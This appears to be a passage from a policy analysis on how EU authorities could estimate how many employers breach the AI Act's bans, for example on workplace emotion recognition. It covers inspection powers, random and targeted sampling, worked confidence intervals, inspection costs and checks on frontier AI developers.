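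The bans took effect in February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them applied only from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Member states had until August 2025 to designate their authorities. In March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered 8 of the 27 member states, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), written for the European Parliament's research service.

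No authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 5 by early December 2026. The Commission's first moves with its new powers concern other parts of the Act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) is about Anthropic and OpenAI, and Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both, possibly that month. The apparent absence of fines four months after enforcement began is almost no evidence about how many employers break the bans.

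The Commission has searched once for banned uses, in a database of AI incidents compiled automatically, mostly from news reports. The database held 3,791 incidents for January 2024 to May 2025. The Commission selected about 30% for closer study, and about two-thirds of those, roughly 750, either fell under Article 5 or resembled the practices it bans. Some concerned emotion recognition at work, but many involved sexual deepfakes, which Article 5 did not yet cover, and others had too little detail to classify. The Commission declined to publish exact proportions because the summaries were so short. Many of the incidents also happened outside Europe, so even an exact count would not have given a European rate.

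### What the yearly reports can contain

Under the current text of the Act, set out in the European Commission's *Article 74*, national authorities must report to the Commission every year "about the use of prohibited practices that occurred during that year" and the measures they took. Read literally, this covers every banned use, found or not, but an authority that relies on complaints and targeted inspections can list only the cases it knows about.

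Such lists would mislead anyone who used them to compare countries. Suppose 2% of employers in one country use a banned system and its authority inspects 1,000 employers at random. In a second country 6% do, but the authority inspects only 100. If both authorities catch 60% of the violators they inspect, the first reports 12 cases and the second about 4, even though noncompliance is three times as common in the second country.

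To make the cases comparable, each authority would also have to report how many organisations it checked, how it chose them and how it looked for violations. Article 74 does not require this, but it doesn't stop an authority from adding it, or an estimate of the cases it missed. The Commission has a reason to ask for this information because it must review the list of bans every year. For its first review, member states told it they had little concrete data.

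### The powers an inspector would have

Article 74 of the AI Act applies an older European Union law on product safety, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), to AI. It treats AI systems as products, and organisations that use them as businesses under supervision. Article 14 of the older law lists the minimum powers that every country must give its authorities, including most of those that a survey of employers would need.

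| What the survey needs | Does the power exist? | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contracts, settings and technical documents | Yes | The employer may hand over an incomplete set |
| Unannounced visits and entry to business premises | Yes | National law may require a judge's permission |
| Purchases under a cover identity | Yes | Works on a seller of software, not on an employer that uses it |
| Names of a seller's customers | Probably, as information on the supply chain | Misses software that employers wrote themselves |
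| Training data and source code | For high-risk systems | The Act does not extend this special access to banned systems |

Under Article 74, inspectors can also carry out visits and covert purchases remotely. Checking a call centre's software settings remotely would be much cheaper than visiting in person, but the employer could hide the feature before sharing its screen.

Inspectors can use covert purchases to find prohibited AI inside organisations. An inspector can pose as a call-centre manager and ask a software company whether its product reads agents' emotions. If the company sells the product for that purpose, it breaks the ban, because Article 5 covers sellers as well as users. Its customer records would then lead inspectors to the employers that bought it.

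### Whether the law allows a random choice

Article 11 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) requires authorities to follow a risk-based approach when they decide which checks to carry out, on which products and on what scale. They must consider possible hazards, a business's past record and complaints, among other things. An authority would therefore find it hard to defend choosing employers purely at random.

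The article does not forbid random selection, though. An authority can choose to inspect voice software in call centres because of its risk, and then pick the call centres at random. It can also give every employer some chance of selection and riskier employers a higher one, as the US tax authority does with tax returns, and then weight the results to correct for the difference. Countries could use the findings in their national surveillance strategies, which the regulation requires to include the available information on how often non-compliant products occur.

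Getting permission for forced entry is a bigger obstacle. When the AI Office needs a judge's permission to enter premises, the judge checks that the measure is "neither arbitrary nor excessive" and may ask why the office suspects an infringement. The office would have no such suspicion about an employer it chose at random. These rules apply to the AI Office, and national courts follow their own law, but a national authority should expect similar questions.

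Refusals would make the estimate much less certain, because the violation is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 employers refuse entry, and inspectors find 12 violators among the other 950. If inspectors catch 60% of violators, there are about 20 among the 950. The rate across all 1,000 employers is then between 2%, if none of the 50 refusers breaks the rule, and 7%, if all of them do. The authority therefore needs the power to fine employers for refusing, or a legal basis that expressly permits random inspections.

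### Why employers make a better list than AI systems

The EU is building a database of AI systems that could serve as a sampling frame for some purposes. According to the European Commission's *Article 71*, most of it will be public. Providers must enter systems of the kinds listed as high-risk in the Act's third annex, such as software for hiring and managing workers, even if they have judged a particular system not to be high-risk. The Commission had proposed exempting systems judged not to be high-risk, but Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI omnibus final green light* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the proposal failed.

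The 2026 amendment kept the duty but weakened it. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the provider of a self-exempted system no longer has to enter a short summary of why it considers the system not to be high-risk, or the list of countries where the system is on the market. Without that list, a national authority that wants to sample self-exempted systems can't tell from the database which of them are on the market in its country.

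The database has other gaps. It lists products, and only public bodies must also register that they use one, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. It therefore does not show which private employers use them. Only certain authorities can see some of the entries for security-related systems. The amendment also postponed the rules that define high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest but did not change the date of the registration duty, so the database will probably have few entries until then.

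No register could list the banned systems themselves, because they have no lawful sellers or users, and registering one would mean admitting to breaking the law. At most, the database may help inspectors find sellers of emotion-recognition software for lawful uses, whose customers might also have used it on their staff.

An authority could try to make its own inventory by surveying organisations. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which enforces the AI Act within the EU's own institutions, surveyed them in 2025. The EDPS reported that the institutions used AI systems more often than they developed them, that generative AI dominated, and that the institutions reported little profiling. The list of institutions is short and complete, so the EDPS could follow up with those that did not reply. The answers still depend on what each institution knew and chose to disclose.

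New York City shows how slowly such inventories improve. A 2023 state audit criticised how the city governed its agencies' use of AI. A follow-up published in 2026 found that the city still had no complete inventory and relied on agencies to report their own tools, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*. The city answered that its latest annual report documented a record number of algorithmic tools, but the total doesn't show whether agencies had more tools or reported them more fully.

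Sampling employers avoids the problem. Violations of the ban on emotion recognition at work happen in workplaces, and employers appear in business registers and social insurance records whether or not they use AI. A violator therefore can't keep itself out of the sampling frame by not disclosing its software. The frame would still miss unregistered employers and firms abroad that monitor remote workers in the EU.

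Most businesses are very small and unlikely to monitor staff with such software, so a simple random sample would waste most visits. The authority could limit the survey to employers with at least ten staff and give call centres, warehouses and other workplaces with heavy monitoring a higher chance of selection. It should also report the share of workers affected, because one banned system at a firm with 5,000 staff can affect more people than ten systems at firms with 20 staff each.

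For emotion recognition in education, lists of schools and universities would serve the same purpose. Social scoring is harder, because the violator could be a benefits office, an insurer, a landlord or a shop. An authority could begin with public bodies and licensed lenders and insurers, for which good lists exist, but it could then report a rate only for those organisations.

### A worked survey of 1,000 employers

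Suppose a country has 200,000 employers with at least ten staff. Its authority draws 1,000 at random, visits them without warning and concludes that 12 use banned emotion recognition. If inspectors catch 60% of violators and never accuse a compliant employer, the estimated noncompliance rate is 1.2% / 0.6 = 2.0%, or 4,000 employers.

With 12 findings in 1,000 visits, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of employers that inspectors would flag is about 0.6% to 2.1%. Dividing by the 60% detection rate gives a noncompliance rate between 1.0% and 3.5%, or between about 2,100 and 7,000 employers. This interval assumes that the detection rate is exactly 60%.

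If inspectors also wrongly accuse 0.5% of compliant employers, about 5 of the 12 findings are false. Correcting for both missed violations and false alarms then gives (1.2 − 0.5) / (60 − 0.5) = 1.2%, with an interval from 0.2% to 2.7%. Such false alarms could plausibly happen if an inspector mistakes a camera that detects tiredness in lorry drivers for an emotion recognition system, or finds emotion recognition in the software but doesn't notice that the employer never switched it on.

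The next table shows the estimate for other error rates. In every cell the inspectors have flagged the same 12 employers.

| False alarm rate | Inspectors catch 40% | Inspectors catch 60% | Inspectors catch 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 0.5% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The authority can remove the false alarms by investigating the 12 flagged employers again. If a specialist team confirms 7 of them, the estimate is still 0.7% / 0.6 = 1.2%, with a narrower interval of 0.5% to 2.4%.

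The authority would also have to estimate the 60% detection rate. It could persuade 100 employers outside the sample to let it set up a mock violation, with a licence, switched-on settings and logs made from actors' recorded voices so that no employee is analysed. Its ordinary inspectors would then visit without knowing which sites were mock ones. If they found 60 of the 100, the detection rate would lie between about 50% and 70%. On its own, that uncertainty would move the first estimate only between 1.7% and 2.4%, much less than sampling error does. But employers with real violations will probably hide them better than volunteers hide mock ones, so the true detection rate is probably lower than this test would suggest.

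Staff surveys could test the detection rate on real cases. Before inspectors visit the 1,000 employers, researchers could ask a few staff at each one whose jobs would show them whether it uses the software, and keep their answers from the inspectors. Suppose the inspectors' 12 findings are all correct, staff at 10 violating employers reported the software, and 6 employers are on both lists. Inspectors caught 6 of the 10 violators that staff reported, a detection rate of 60%, and the two lists imply 12 × 10 / 6 = 20 violators in the sample. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Both lists would also miss software that only a few managers know about, so the estimate of 20 is probably too low.

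The mock sites give a fairly precise detection rate for artificial cases, while the surveys give a rough one for real cases. If the surveys' rate were clearly lower, the authority should trust the higher estimate of noncompliance that it implies.

### What the survey would cost

Suppose each visit takes two inspectors three working days each, including preparation and writing up. A thousand visits then take 6,000 working days, or 30 inspectors for a year at 200 days each. The 100 mock sites would need about three more inspectors, and the second investigations less than one. A visit could take much longer at a firm with hundreds of programs.

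A single sample of 1,000 employers could cover all 27 EU countries about as precisely as it covers one, because the total number of employers hardly affects precision. The visits would take 34 inspectors a year, which is a lot for one country. Split across the EU, they average 37 visits per country, or little more than one inspector's work for a year.

The results would then be meaningful only when pooled across countries. If inspectors flag 1.2% of employers everywhere and each country makes 37 visits, each country has a 64% chance of finding no cases. About 17 of the 27 annual reports would record none, even though thousands of employers were breaking the ban. The Commission would have to collect the results of every visit, including those that found nothing, and publish a single estimate.

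The Act's provision on joint investigations does not fit this design well, because it concerns high-risk systems that pose a serious risk in at least two countries. The authorities would probably have to agree voluntarily on the sampling and the inspection method. They would also have to apply the same definition of a violation, or differences in how inspectors in two countries judge violations would look like differences in how employers there behave.

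Surveys of 1,000 visits each would probably be too small to show whether enforcement works. If inspectors found 12 violators one year and the true rate then halved, they would expect to find 6 the next year, and chance could easily produce that difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, they would need about 4,000 visits in each survey.

### Frontier developers, where an authority can check every firm

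Only a few dozen companies develop the most advanced general-purpose models, so the AI Office doesn't need to sample them. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies on 1 September. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able since August to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

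If the office checks all the companies, there is no sampling error. The checks can still miss breaches, and this can matter more than sampling error did. Suppose the office examines all 30 companies, finds 3 in breach of some duty, and has a 50% chance of detecting each breach. The best estimate is 6 companies in breach, but anything from 3 to 14 would be consistent with the result at 95% confidence. Since the office has already checked every company, it can narrow this range only by making its checks more thorough.

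A second inspection helps if it can catch what the first missed. Three teams that read the same documents from the developer may all miss what the documents leave out. It would be better to have one team test the model, another examine records of its use and a third interview staff.

A company that knows it will face a check can also prepare for it, as Indian factories could for their auditors' scheduled visits. The office should therefore randomise what it checks within the company. It could draw at random the days, models and internal records to examine, and reveal its choices to the developer only when the check begins.

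Such checks take many people. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), roughly one for each company that Mills reports. Since the office knows every company by name, a published account of what it checked at each one and what it could not see is more useful than a noncompliance rate.

### The case for sending the same inspectors to suspects

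The strongest objection to randomly surveying 1,000 of the 200,000 employers is that about 980 of the visits would go to firms that obey the ban. Suppose the authority instead used complaints, insiders' reports and software sellers' customer lists to pick 1,000 employers, 20% of them violators. At the same detection rate of 60%, it would catch 120 violators instead of 12. The survey would therefore leave illegal monitoring in place at 108 workplaces where the authority could have stopped it.

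Targeting also makes more difference while the ban is new. Some employers may not know that a feature they bought years ago is now illegal, and a few well-publicised fines could persuade many of them to switch it off. Acting against one software company could end the practice at hundreds of its customers at once. If an authority would act the same way whether the rate was 1% or 3%, measuring the rate is a poor use of its first inspectors.

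But whether 120 cases amount to success depends on how many employers broke the ban. If 0.3% of the 200,000 did, the authority would have found a fifth of the violators and could hope to work through the rest in a few years. If 3% did, it would have found only 2% of them and would never get through the rest, so it should spend its effort on software sellers, publicity and higher fines instead. The authority could not work out from the complaints or the targeted visits which situation it was in.

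A small random sample would settle part of this. If an authority made 900 visits to suspects and 100 to employers drawn at random, it would give up about 11 of the 120 cases. If the 100 random visits found nothing, the rule of three, adjusted for a detection rate of 60%, would put the noncompliance rate below about 5%. That is too rough to distinguish 0.3% from 3%. If every EU country did the same, the 2,700 random visits could distinguish the two rates, because they would find about 5 violators at the lower rate and about 49 at the higher one.
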